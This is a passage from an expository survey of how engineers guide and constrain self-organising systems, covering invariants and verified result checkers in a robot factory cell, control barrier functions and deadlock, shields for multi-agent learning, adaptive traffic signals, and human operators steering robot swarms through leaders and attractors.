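Noël and Zambonelli advise giving the software the same structure as the problem. Each robot gets its own agent, which uses only what that robot could perceive or hear from others. Robots that see a victim or an unexplored area announce it, others pass the message on, and a robot with nothing useful in view goes where it is needed. They stress that this division into agents limits which group behaviours can emerge. They do not settle how a robot should choose between two calls for help, which is much of the difficulty.

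Sometimes designers can still derive the result mathematically. Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025), in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics*, analysed a swarm that has to spread over an area according to a map, with more agents in some patches than in others. Each agent has the map. From time to time it estimates the density in its own patch and in one randomly chosen neighbouring patch, and it moves if the neighbour seems to be at least as short of agents, relative to the map, as its own patch. For large swarms and maps without sharp contrasts, the remaining error is:

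E = [(1 + 4β/α) / (1 + 4β/α + 4/(√(2π)·Mσ))]²

E is the mean squared error as a share of what it would be if the agents spread out evenly. M is the number of patches, α is how often an agent takes measurements, and β is how often collisions knock it into another patch at average density. Mσ is the typical error in comparing two patches, relative to the average density. Without collisions, E is about 0.3% when Mσ is 10%, and 15% when Mσ is 100%. If collisions are as frequent as measurements, E rises to about 6% and 57%, respectively.

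A designer can therefore work out, before building anything, how good the sensors must be. The analysis also predicts that different maps take about equally long to produce, and simulations confirmed this for three maps. In smaller swarms, better sensors eventually stop helping. Hindes and colleagues tested the theory only in simulation. It also depends on every agent having the complete map, so a user who changes the goal must get a new map to all of them.

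Copying nature is an older approach. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, inferred a statistical rule from observations of the ant *Formica polyctena* and report that robot swarms using it cooperated without central control and with little computation. But a rule that works for ants usually has to be changed to suit an engineer's goal. Gershenson (2020), in *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes an attempt to stop metro trains from bunching with a signal modelled on pheromone. Pheromone fades, but the designers needed a signal that grows with the time since the last train passed, so they invented an "antipheromone" that builds up at each point on the line until a train erases it. Each train uses it to keep similar distances to the trains ahead and behind.

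In a simulation of Line 1 of the Mexico City Metro, service stopped for 15 minutes. With the antipheromone, the trains returned to good spacing in less than half an hour. Under the current control method, they did not recover in the simulation. On the real line, recovery requires human intervention and takes an hour or more.

Designers can also proceed by trial and error. Gershenson's earlier design method has five stages: representation, modelling, simulation, application and evaluation. Designers can return to an earlier stage at any point. In the modelling stage, they look for *friction*, where one unit's gain is smaller than the loss it causes the others, and for *mediators* that reduce it, such as traffic rules.

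The method's main example is a set of traffic lights that coordinate without exchanging messages. The first idea failed. In the second, each red light added up the time that cars spent approaching it or waiting at it, and requested green once the total reached a threshold. Eight cars waiting five seconds therefore counted as much as one car waiting 40 seconds. Cars gathered into convoys, and large convoys got a green light before they arrived. This worked very well in light traffic, but it worked very badly in heavy traffic because the lights changed too quickly. Adding a minimum green time fixed this. A further rule stopped the lights from cutting off the tail of a convoy unless the convoy was long.

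In a simulation with traffic in four directions and some cars turning, this last version raised average speed by 30% over fixed timing, halved the number of stopped cars and cut waiting time to about a seventh. In dense traffic, however, convoys could grow until they blocked the junction behind them. A later version gives priority to the street with more free space beyond the junction. Each of these faults was found only because somebody simulated the conditions that caused it.

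Evolutionary search can automate the choice of local rules by testing whole sets of them in simulation. Prothmann's junctions used it to create signal plans. Gershenson calls such methods "blind" because they vary rules at random and look only at the effects, but recommends them where the link between individual and group performance is too obscure for other methods to work. Dittrich and Kreyssig add that every known method explores only part of the space of possible rules, and that most lack a theoretical foundation.

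### Guiding without dictating

All these methods look for rules that lead to a chosen result. *Guided self-organisation* is less demanding because designers only restrict the paths a system can take and leave it free within them. *Entropy Methods in Guided Self-Organisation* (Prokopenko and Gershenson, 2014) distinguishes this kind of constraint from control, which steers a system precisely to an outcome. For example, a warehouse manager can close an aisle and leave the robots to plan their own routes. If the constraints are right, every state the system can still reach is acceptable, so nobody has to choose among those states.

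Prokopenko (2017), in *Modelling complex systems and guided self-organisation*, compares this to "herding cats" and lists three things a designer can choose: the rules of interaction, the constraints and the network that connects the units. Some researchers in the field take the stricter view that guidance may change the units' surroundings but not how they make decisions. Someone who puts an extra source of pheromone near an ants' nest changes where the ants go but not how they choose, so the new trail would still count as self-organised.

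The stricter line is hard to apply, although it explains how outside influence and self-organisation can coexist. In December 2016, researchers tested signs at a busy Mexico City metro station. The signs showed where the train doors would open and asked passengers to leave room for people getting off. Gershenson reports that boarding became more orderly and that passengers began to queue, sometimes up the stairs, without anyone suggesting it. The signs changed only the platform, but they worked by changing what passengers decided to do. Gershenson also notes that traffic lights are part of the cars' environment and cars are part of the lights' environment. A new rule for the lights therefore changes the surroundings if the cars are treated as the system, but changes the units' decisions if the lights are.

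Two experiments from 2026 test the idea on *cellular automata*, grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours. Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, trained cells to form small pictures such as flowers and butterflies. In one version, a starting pattern laid over the grid set the goal, and the same update rule produced every picture. In the other, every cell received the goal as an input to its rule.

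The researchers then made the cells less reliable, lowering each cell's chance of updating at each step from 75% in training to as little as 25% in the tests. The version with starting patterns was hardly affected, while the version without them soon failed. The version with starting patterns also lost less accuracy as the number of pictures rose to 16, despite having slightly fewer adjustable parameters (about 1,400 against 1,500). The starting patterns were only rough sketches of the pictures, and they seem to have worked by giving the cells an easier route to the finished picture.

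This is good evidence that a goal placed in the surroundings can survive faults better than one placed in the rules. But the advantage was clear only when training had included unreliable cells. Montero and colleagues trained the starting patterns and the update rule together, so the rule had adapted to this kind of guidance. The result does not mean that an engineer could steer an existing swarm just by arranging its starting positions.

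In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) left the rules unchanged. They used Lenia, a cellular automaton in which compact patterns can hold together and travel across the grid. At each step, a learning program observed the grid and could slightly raise or lower the values in one small circle or do nothing. Its task was to keep the total of all cell values near a target, and most training runs penalised each action, which favoured creating a pattern that would sustain itself. The program created such patterns more often than simpler strategies did, and the researchers checked the results by running the grid for another 5,000 steps without interference. A second program learned to change a pattern's direction of travel, and people used it to guide patterns through a maze, giving new directions as they went.

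These nudges do not fit the strict distinction either, since a cell's value is part of both its own state and its neighbours' surroundings. The experiment differs from emergent control in that the program observes the result and keeps correcting it. Because of that feedback, the people at the maze could change their minds.

### When the translation is wrong

A user of pure emergent control sets a new goal and waits. In the first example, with k at 0.1 per second, closing 95% of the gap to a new target takes about 30 seconds. Meanwhile, the user cannot easily tell a slow change from a failed one. A user who asked for three clusters and sees four has a harder problem, because the fourth may be a chance variation, a cluster about to disappear, or a sign that the measured relation no longer holds.

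No component compares the result with the goal, so the system cannot correct a wrong translation itself. The user has to notice the error, work out which rule to change and get the change to every unit. Dittrich and Kreyssig acknowledge that user demands are harder to include than in feedback control. They also warn that the units in a widely distributed system would not all switch to new rules at once, and that the mixture of old and new rules could cause oscillation or chaos. An attempt to correct a harmful pattern could therefore make it temporarily worse.

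Gershenson answers that engineers should "give up the desire to control completely our systems", because conventional designs also meet situations that nobody planned for. This is a fair point about prediction, but it is less persuasive about correction, since an operator may still be able to stop a problem they failed to foresee. Waiting for a revised rule may be acceptable for metro queues or traffic delays, but it would not be for robots working near people.

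Dittrich and Kreyssig suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an observer and a controller to units that already follow well-chosen rules. In the clustering model, the observer would count the clusters and the controller would change the population size whenever the count stayed wrong. The units would still do most of the organising, but the user would again depend on someone or something measuring the whole system.

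## Enforcing limits on a self-organising system

Designers want a guarantee against bad states when a single one does lasting damage, as when two robots collide or a half-finished part leaves a factory. Well-chosen local rules are not enough in these cases, even with a controller to correct the result. To avoid prescribing every action, designers specify what must not happen and leave the units free to do anything else.

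### Restoring a broken invariant

*A Specification and Construction Paradigm for Organic Computing Systems* (Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues, 2008) introduced the *Restore Invariant Approach*. The designer writes the limits as an *invariant*, a condition that is either true or false in any state. While the invariant is true, the units may behave in any way. When a failure makes it false, the system must reorganise until it is true again. The invariant works much like the boundary of the acceptance space, although it does not score states.

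Their example is a factory cell with three robots and two self-driving carts. Every workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened, in that order. Each robot has all three tools, but changing tools is slow, so each robot normally does one task and the carts carry workpieces between them. Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures*, write the invariant for this cell as two conditions:

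1. For every tool that a workpiece in the cell needs, at least one robot has that tool as its assigned tool.
2. Every robot's assigned tool is one that it has in working order.

Suppose that robot A inserts screws, B drills and C tightens. Güdemann and colleagues describe two failures in a row:

| Event | A's working tools | Invariant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | drill, insert, tighten | true | none |
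| A's drill breaks | insert, tighten | true, because A only inserts | none |
| A's inserting tool breaks | tighten | false | A and C swap tasks and the carts take new routes |

The controller may assign the robots any roles that satisfy the invariant. After the second failure, A can only tighten, but B can keep drilling while C inserts, or C can drill while B inserts. The controller also searches for new roles when a new order makes the old ones unsuitable, for example when the next parts need three holes and no screws.

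The factory owner cares about the product, so Nafz and colleagues set out to prove that the robots always apply the tools in the right order and that every workpiece leaving the cell is finished. They split the proof into two parts. The part about the robots assumes that the controller only hands out assignments that satisfy the invariant, and only while the robots are standing still. The part about the controller assumes that the robots stand still until it tells them to resume. A general theorem then combines the parts, provided that no component's behaviour violates what another relies on. One proof covers all identical robots, so the result holds for any finite number of them, even if some join or fail during operation.

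### Checking the answer instead of the search

The controller has to find a new assignment, and the programs that do this are hard to verify. In *Ensuring Correct Self-Reconfiguration in Safety-Critical Applications by Verified Result Checking*, Fischer, Nafz and colleagues (2011) used a general-purpose constraint solver with about 40,000 lines of code and a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, which can return wrong answers. They did not prove either program correct, but added a short program, the *result checker*, that tests each proposed assignment against the invariant before any robot receives it.

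This helps because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. In the factory, the search might propose that A insert screws although A's inserting tool is broken. The checker compares A's assigned tool with its working tools, blocks the proposal and reports which condition failed. The search can then run again, or a different search can take over.

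Fischer and colleagues proved the checker correct with a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. For the condition that robots are assigned only tools they have, the team needed five intermediate results, averaging 25 steps each, and the prover automated 77% of the work. A bad search program can still waste time, but the checker keeps forbidden assignments from reaching the robots. Engineers can therefore replace the search program, even while the factory is running, without proving anything new.

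Fischer and colleagues did not prove how long the search takes or that it ever finishes. Their proof also does not cover their translation of the verified checker into Java code.

### Detection, time and spares

An invariant can only be restored if the means to do so exist. Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*, put this into the formula that the controller must satisfy:

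always (INV is false → eventually (INV is true or Θ is true))

INV is the invariant, and Θ is an escape clause such as "not enough spare tools are left". If Θ only means that the search reported no solution, a program that always reported this would satisfy the formula. If Θ can never be true, the formula requires a repair even when every drill in the factory is broken.

The three-robot cell has nine tools. Each robot uses one assigned tool and keeps the others as spares, which lets the cell recover from any two tool failures. Of the 84 possible combinations of three failures, six are fatal, because either the same tool breaks on all three robots or one robot loses all its tools. Letting robots change tools between steps would make the second kind survivable but would slow production. The placement of spares also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues, who describe a version of the same cell, point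 out that three copies of a tool on one robot protect against worn tools but not against the loss of the robot.

The system also has to detect the failure. A sensor can report a broken tool, but a robot that has failed completely reports nothing. In the 2011 design, neighbouring units therefore exchange regular "alive" messages and treat silence as a failure. Both methods would probably miss a robot that kept sending messages while drilling crooked holes.

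The robots involved in a reorganisation stand still until it is finished. For a cell with three robots, five carts and two stores, Güdemann and colleagues report that the constraint solver needed a couple of seconds, but the number of possible assignments can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The 2011 design avoids searching the whole factory, and the robots outside the repair keep working. A robot that loses a tool sends requests to its neighbours, one after another, to join a temporary group until a member has the missing tool. If the nearest spare tool is far away, the group becomes large and the repair more complicated.

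Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this kind of reorganisation suits only tasks without hard real-time deadlines. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a workpiece, but two robots on a collision course cannot wait for a search to finish, so they need a method that acts before they break the limit.

### Barrier functions for moving robots

A *control barrier function*, h, assigns a number to every state x of the system. The designer chooses h so that the safe states are exactly those with h(x) ≥ 0. The robots may then do anything that satisfies this inequality:

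dh/dt ≥ −γ · h(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant. The inequality allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but not to fall at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality therefore never leaves the set.

Each robot first chooses the action it would take if there were no limit, uᵢ*. An optimisation program then looks for the actions uᵢ that satisfy the inequality and differ as little as possible from those choices:

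minimise Σ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ*‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ · h(x)

If the chosen actions are already safe, nothing changes.

Take two robots that must stay at least 1 metre apart and are driving straight at each other, each wanting to go at 1 metre per second. If d is the distance between them, a suitable function is h = d² − 1. With a closing speed of c, h changes at a rate of −2dc. Setting γ to 1 per second gives c ≤ (d² − 1)/(2d), and the smallest correction slows both robots equally:

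| Distance (m) | h | Highest permitted closing speed (m/s) | Speed of each robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 2.40 | 1.00 (unchanged) |
| 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The correction begins at about 4.2 metres. After that the robots creep towards the 1-metre limit but never cross it. If each robot's goal lies directly behind the other robot, they stay there permanently. Swerving would solve the problem, but the optimisation slows the robots down instead because that is the smaller change.

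In a *deadlock*, the robots stay safe but cannot complete their task. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), which tested barrier functions in simulation and on physical robots, already reported this as an unsolved problem. It also warned that in a crowd, safety constraints can conflict so that no action satisfies them all. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the push of the safety constraints cancels the pull towards the goals. It proves that deadlocked states lie on the boundary of the safe set, and it gives a provably correct method for the robots to free themselves without central control.

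Later work tries to keep robots moving from the start. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) adjusts the robots' speeds before they block one another. Its proof that exactly one best adjustment always exists assumes that no two robots have the same velocity, so it does not cover cases where two robots have already stopped. *FORMULA* (2026) learns its barrier functions with neural networks and slightly shifts the robots' intended positions when it detects a stall. In one simulation, this got four robots through a crossing where they had blocked one another. The largest simulated formations had eight followers, and the method has not yet been tested on physical robots.

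Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, go furthest in combining the two aims. They add a *yielding matrix*, a table of numbers that sets how readily each robot gives way to each of the others. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if the matrix and the robots' ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. Their other evidence comes from simulations.

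Rostomyan and colleagues also account for the fact that robots cannot change speed instantly, which the two-robot example ignores. If each robot could brake at only 0.25 metres per second squared, it would need 2 metres to stop from full speed. The pair would have to start braking when they were 5 metres apart, so a correction that began at 4.2 metres would come too late. Rostomyan and colleagues show that limited braking causes some violation that no tuning of the optimisation can remove. They compensate by enforcing a larger safety margin than they need.

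### Shields for groups of learning agents

Agents that learn by trial and error pose a further problem, because they try actions whose effects they do not know. A *shield* is a program that checks an agent's intended action and blocks it if it is unsafe. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) explain in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that a shield keeps an agent safe both during and after training, whatever the agent has learned. Rewarding agents for safe behaviour does not guarantee that they will be safe.

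One way to build a shield is to work backwards from a list of forbidden states, such as two robots in the same square of a grid. The program adds every state from which no choice of actions is certain to avoid the list, and repeats this until it finds no more. In a corridor one square wide, for example, two robots that can neither stop nor reverse are bound to collide if they enter from opposite ends, so the shield has to keep one of them out.

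The list of possible situations soon becomes unmanageable as agents are added. On a grid of 100 squares, one robot has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 combinations and five have 10 billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compares a single shield that monitors all the agents with a set of smaller shields that each cover part of the system. When an agent moves from one area to another, a different shield takes over. In the experiments, both versions kept the agents safe throughout training without making the learned behaviour worse, and the smaller shields handled larger groups better.

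Xiao (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that shields become overcautious and hard to compute when there are many agents, and proposes shields that merge and split as the agents move. These shields rely on a model of the surroundings that the agents learn during early exploration. Because the model is approximate, the safety guarantee holds only with high probability, and it is unclear what protects the agents before the model is good enough.

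A shield can also avoid interfering with most agents. Brorholt and colleagues describe a design in which every agent has a safe backup behaviour and only as many agents as necessary switch to it. In their own approach, each agent's shield guarantees certain behaviour from that agent, assuming certain behaviour from the others, much as in the factory proof. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of research.

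### Traffic lights that optimise until a queue gets too long

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, apply a limit to traffic signals, without the learning used in Organic Traffic Control. They took the idea from pedestrians at a narrow passage, where the direction of flow reverses once the crowd on one side presses hard enough. In their system, each junction calculates a priority for every stream of traffic:

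πᵢ = n̂ᵢ / (τᵢ + ĝᵢ + pᵢ)

n̂ᵢ is the predicted number of vehicles that will clear the junction, including those about to arrive, and ĝᵢ is the green time they need. τᵢ is the safety gap before the light can turn green, and pᵢ is a penalty for interrupting another stream. The priority is therefore the number of vehicles served per second, and the stream with the highest priority gets the green light. Because the prediction includes groups of cars that have not yet arrived, green waves can form without a central plan.

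The rule puts small streets at a disadvantage. In the simulations, a two-lane main road clears one vehicle a second, while a one-lane side street clears one every two seconds. The main road's priority is 1 as long as it has a green light and a queue, but the side street's priority can never exceed 0.5, however many cars are waiting.

A second rule protects them. If the number of vehicles to be served in a stream reaches a threshold, the junction puts that stream on a list, and it serves the list in order before it goes back to optimising. Each stream stays on the list until its queue is gone or a maximum green time has passed. The threshold falls as the wait gets longer:

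n_crit = Q · T · (T_max − z) / (T_max − T)

Q is the average arrival rate, T the desired time between services, T_max the longest permitted time, and z the expected length of the current interval. For a side street with 180 vehicles an hour, a T of 120 seconds and a T_max of 180 seconds, the threshold is 12 vehicles when z is 60 seconds, 6 at 120 and 0 at 180. The street is therefore served after three minutes even if almost no vehicles are waiting.

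Lämmer and Helbing simulated a junction with four streams and compared three versions with a conventional fixed cycle:

| Rules in use | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising only | Shorter queues than the fixed cycle | Queues grow without limit above about 60% utilisation |
| Stabilising only | Longer queues | Longer queues, but they stay finite |
| Both | Shorter queues | Shorter queues |

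Each rule failed in a different way when used alone, but the combination beat the fixed cycle throughout. It also made queue lengths vary less when vehicles arrived in irregular groups.

Checking each junction separately is not enough. In another test, Lämmer and Helbing connected two junctions that each worked well alone under a simple rule of clearing one queue before turning to the next. Once connected, the junctions became unstable, each holding its light green for empty streets while queues elsewhere grew without limit. With the same traffic, the combined rules kept the queues finite and served every stream within 120 seconds.

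The combined rules also produced shorter queues than fixed-cycle lights on a simulated grid of 81 junctions, up to about 18,700 vehicles an hour, at which point the first junctions became overloaded. The fixed-cycle lights were a weak baseline, because they started at random times and so had no planned green waves. In a harder test, Helbing and Lämmer simulated central Dresden and compared their method with an up-to-date adaptive controller that used green waves. Their method appeared to reduce both the average travel time and its variation.

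All these results come from simulations. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel found that the published version could not handle realistic road networks, and they had to add support for separate lanes, minimum green times, brief overloads and simultaneous green lights for compatible streams.

### What can be proved

Kantert and colleagues object that a system which learns its responses has no specific control law, so that "good behaviour cannot be proven". They think that such systems can still be shown to work well in changing environments. Whether they are right about proof depends on what "good behaviour" includes. Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which state that something good eventually does. The methods above mostly prove the first kind:

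| Method | What designers can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restore Invariant Approach | No unfinished workpiece leaves the cell | Whether any workpiece leaves it |
| Basic barrier functions | The robots keep their distance | Whether they reach their goals |
| Shields | The agents never enter a forbidden state | Whether they learn the task well |
| Lämmer and Helbing's signals | Every stream gets a green light within T_max | How long drivers wait on average |

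A system that stood still for ever would pass in the first two rows. Kantert and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can prove a learning system will perform well in conditions nobody has modelled. Only trials can give evidence of that. But their objection doesn't apply to limits, because the result checker blocks a forbidden assignment whatever program proposed it, so the proof doesn't have to predict what the system will learn.

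Some proofs do go beyond limits. Lämmer and Helbing derive a condition under which queues stay finite:

T ≥ Σ τᵢ / (1 − u)

Here u is the utilisation, which is each stream's traffic divided by the most it could carry with a permanent green light, summed over all streams. With four safety gaps of 5 seconds and a T of 120 seconds, the condition holds up to a utilisation of 0.83. Rostomyan and colleagues' proof against deadlock is another example. In both cases the controller follows a fixed formula, which Kantert and colleagues say a learning system lacks.

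A proof that a system will stay within its limits applies to a model of the system, and the real system may differ. Lämmer and Helbing assume that there is always room on the next road for cars leaving a junction, so their model leaves out the kind of gridlock that a city would most want to prevent. In the two-robot example, if the sensors overestimate the distance by 20 centimetres, the program will calculate that h is positive when the robots are already too close. Nafz and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by letting the surroundings change almost anything in their model, including which tools work, but they still assume that the controller receives information about these changes.

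### Who writes the limits, and what they leave out

Developers usually derive the limits from the requirements for a particular system, and some of those limits settle conflicts between people. T_max determines how long drivers on a side street may have to wait for the benefit of those on the main road. Lämmer and Helbing justify a maximum by pointing out that drivers who wait too long are more likely to run a red light, but this does not show that three minutes is fair. A yielding matrix raises the same issue if the robots belong to different owners, since somebody has to decide whose robots give way.

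The limits on the factory cell did not cover every harm. Güdemann and colleagues noticed that a new assignment could satisfy every condition in the invariant and still make the carts collide on their way between robots. The conditions concerned tools, tasks and connections, not the carts' positions, so the result checker would have approved the assignment. Güdemann and colleagues expect such hidden links in many systems whose software represents physical objects, and they know of no general solution. They also leave open how to show that an invariant correctly separates good states from bad ones.

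Limits on single units are especially likely to miss a harmful pattern in the group. Lifts that travel up and down together can all stay within their speed limits and open their doors only at the right floor. A designer can add a spacing rule to prevent this bunching, but has no reason to do so without knowing that it happens.

A stricter alternative is to permit only states that trials have shown to be harmless. This would prevent many unforeseen harms, but it would also block new responses to unforeseen failures, which were the reason for letting the system organise itself. The choice depends on whether it is worse to block a harmless state or to permit a harmful one. Stopping in every unfamiliar state is acceptable in a factory, but in a network of traffic lights it could cause a jam.

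Once a harm has been discovered, adding a limit to prevent it is fairly easy. Engineers in the factory would write another condition and verify a short checker for it, and could leave the search program unchanged. With barrier functions, they would add another function h. But each new limit leaves the units fewer permitted actions, which makes it more likely that they will have none in some crowded situation.

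The new limit also comes too late for whoever was harmed first. Measures of emergent order offer some protection because they can reveal an unusual pattern that nobody described in advance. A person still has to judge whether the pattern is dangerous and decide whether to step in.

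## Steering a swarm through a human operator

An operator who steps in may face hundreds of robots at once, each responding to its neighbours instead of waiting for orders. An automatic controller can choose many interventions, but Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, give three reasons to have a human operator as well. The operator can notice that the robots' own rules are failing, may know things the robots' sensors cannot detect, and can tell the robots when the goal has changed. Barca, in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that an operator can take responsibility for decisions in high-risk tasks.

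### Four ways to direct a swarm

Kolling and colleagues wrote the first survey of this field, when most robot swarms existed only in laboratories and simulations. Their division of control methods into four types is still useful.

The operator can switch the swarm between a small set of algorithms stored on the robots, for behaviours such as gathering, spreading out or flocking. A single short message is enough, because the robots coordinate and avoid obstacles by themselves. However, the operator has to predict what a behaviour will do from the robots' current positions.

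An operator can also adjust the parameters of a single algorithm, such as the distance within which robots match their neighbours' direction. Kolling and colleagues found hardly any experiments in which people did this while a swarm was running. In one design, the operator would set the "personality" of simulated drones, including how readily each drone follows suggestions, but its developers ran no user studies.

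The operator can also place signals in the environment, such as virtual pheromones or beacons, which affect only nearby robots and keep working after the operator has turned to something else. As with other changes to the environment, the robots keep their own rules. Operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. However, this method is harder for beginners. In a foraging experiment with seven behaviours, untrained operators did better when they selected behaviours directly than when they placed beacons that triggered the same behaviours.

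Finally, the operator can drive a few robots, called *leaders*, by remote control and let the others react to them. The other robots recognise an explicit leader and pass on its instructions. A tacit leader looks like any other robot and influences its neighbours only because they average their headings with its own. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) compares the two. In one example, an explicit order needed 20 rounds of communication to take hold, while averaging needed 4,000. But averaging smooths out sensor errors, and when there were such errors, the explicitly led swarm spread out more than the tacitly led one.

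The number of leaders matters too. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) varied how many communication links could separate a robot from its nearest leader. Operators reached far fewer goals when the limit was two links than when every robot had a direct link to a leader. Raising the limit to three links made no significant further difference.

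Robots could take spoken orders before today's language models existed. Kolling and colleagues describe robots that respond when a person looks at them and speaks. A language model can accept freer requests, such as "keep away from the smoke", but it must still turn each one into a behaviour, a parameter, a signal or an order to a leader. This makes a goal easier to state, but it does not make the swarm respond sooner, and it adds a translation that may be wrong, as in emergent control.

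### How the work grows with the number of robots

When robots work independently, for example by searching separate rooms, the operator has to attend to each in turn. The number of robots that one person can handle, the *fan-out*, is at most:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it. If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle six robots, and twelve robots would take two people.

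If the robots coordinate among themselves, the operator can mark an area on a map and send any number of them there with one action. The operator's effort then stays constant as the swarm grows, which is the main attraction of swarms for operators. If the operator has to coordinate the robots, as when several of them push one box, the effort grows faster than the number of robots.

The operator's effort stays constant only if the whole swarm has one goal. Kolling and colleagues expect complex tasks to require several groups with different orders, so the operator's effort would grow at least as fast as the number of groups. Groups that cross paths and disturb one another would need even more attention.

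Operators have to interpret what a swarm sends back as well as give it orders. Sycara notes that interpreting information accounted for 77% of human effort in operations with Predator drones, and a larger swarm sends back more pictures. Software that picked out the most informative images could cover 70% of an area with ten still frames instead of six 15-minute videos, and operators who used it made fewer errors in spotting victims. Alerting operators to failed robots also helped, but when all the failures were of the same kind, a plain alarm worked better than telling operators which robot to repair next.

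### How few robots must the operator drive?

Leaders are useful only if a few of them can move all the others. Network theory offers an exact answer to a demanding version of this problem. A network is *controllable* if someone who drives certain units can bring the whole network from any state to any other. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, calculate the smallest number of driver nodes, N_D, from the network's links alone:

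N_D = max(N − |M\*|, 1)

N is the number of units. A *matching* is a set of links in which no two start at the same unit and no two end at the same unit. M\* is a largest possible matching, and |M\*| is the number of links in it.

Take five robots with four links, where an arrow means that one robot influences another:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E

A matching cannot contain both A → B and A → C, because both start at A. The links A → B, B → D and C → E form a matching, and no matching can be larger because only three robots have outgoing links. N_D is therefore 5 − 3 = 2. The drivers are the robots that no link in the matching points to, here A and C.

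The matching splits the network into two chains, A → B → D and C → E, and the operator drives the first robot in each. If the operator drove A alone, then B and C would both receive A's signal, and the operator could not send them to unrelated places.

If the five robots formed a ring, the matching would contain all five links and the subtraction would give zero, but the formula sets a minimum of 1 because the operator has to drive at least one robot. If the only links ran from A to each of the other four, the matching would contain only one link, and the operator would need four drivers.

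That last result shows why the most influential robot may be a poor choice for controlling the whole swarm. Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend not to be the best-connected units. Sparse networks with very uneven connections were the hardest to control, while dense networks with even connections needed only a few drivers.

The count depends on what the network diagram includes. If each robot also has internal dynamics, such as a tendency to return to its own default speed, the diagram needs a link from each robot to itself. These five links form a matching of size five, so N_D falls from 2 to 1 and A alone is enough. B and C still receive the same signal, but if they return to their defaults at different rates, the operator can use the difference to separate them.

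The matching result holds for almost all combinations of link strengths, according to *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), which develops an alternative model with the dynamics on the links. Robots with exactly the same rates and strengths are among the exceptions, and the robots in a swarm are often identical. If B and C are identical, any difference between them fades at a rate that A cannot change.

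Robots that differ slightly are controllable in theory but hardly in practice. For example, suppose robot A pulls robots B and C away from their home positions with equal strength, and they return at rates of 1.00 and 1.01 per second. In a simple linear model, each follower settles at A's displacement divided by its own return rate. To hold B and C 1 metre apart, A would have to move 101 metres, which would carry B 101 metres and C 100 metres from home. A 1% error in either robot's response would then shift it by about 1 metre, as much as the separation the operator wanted.

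Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* that the energy needed to move a network in different directions depends strongly on the number of driver nodes. The energy needed is feasible when every unit receives its own input, but then there is no reason to use leaders. N_D is therefore a lower limit on the number of drivers, not a recommended number. The links in a moving swarm also change as robots pass one another, so the right drivers may change from minute to minute.

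The theory also requires more than most operators want. An operator who sends a flock north does not need to choose each robot's position within it.

### Choosing a group pattern instead of directing individuals

Many swarms have a few *attractors*, patterns they return to after a small disturbance. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich (2014) propose that the operator choose among these patterns and leave the details to the robots. They simulated 100 agents that moved at constant speed and followed the three flocking rules, matching direction only with neighbours within a certain radius. The agents formed either a flock, which travels in one direction, or a ring, which circles one place. An operator could keep a swarm circling over one site, turn it into a flock to travel, and then make it circle over another.

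The radius for matching directions determines which pattern is likely. At a radius of 8 units, swarms that started from random positions formed a flock about as often as a ring. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the radius at 8 and tried to push the swarm from one pattern to the other through some of its members, which they call *stakeholders*. In one version, a stakeholder replaces its usual attraction to its neighbours with a mixture:

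pull = ρ · (direction to the operator's point) + (1 − ρ) · (pull of the neighbours)

Here ρ is the priority of the operator's influence, from 0 to 1. The program rescales the result to a fixed strength. The stakeholder still matches directions and avoids collisions, so it responds to the swarm, unlike a remote-controlled leader.

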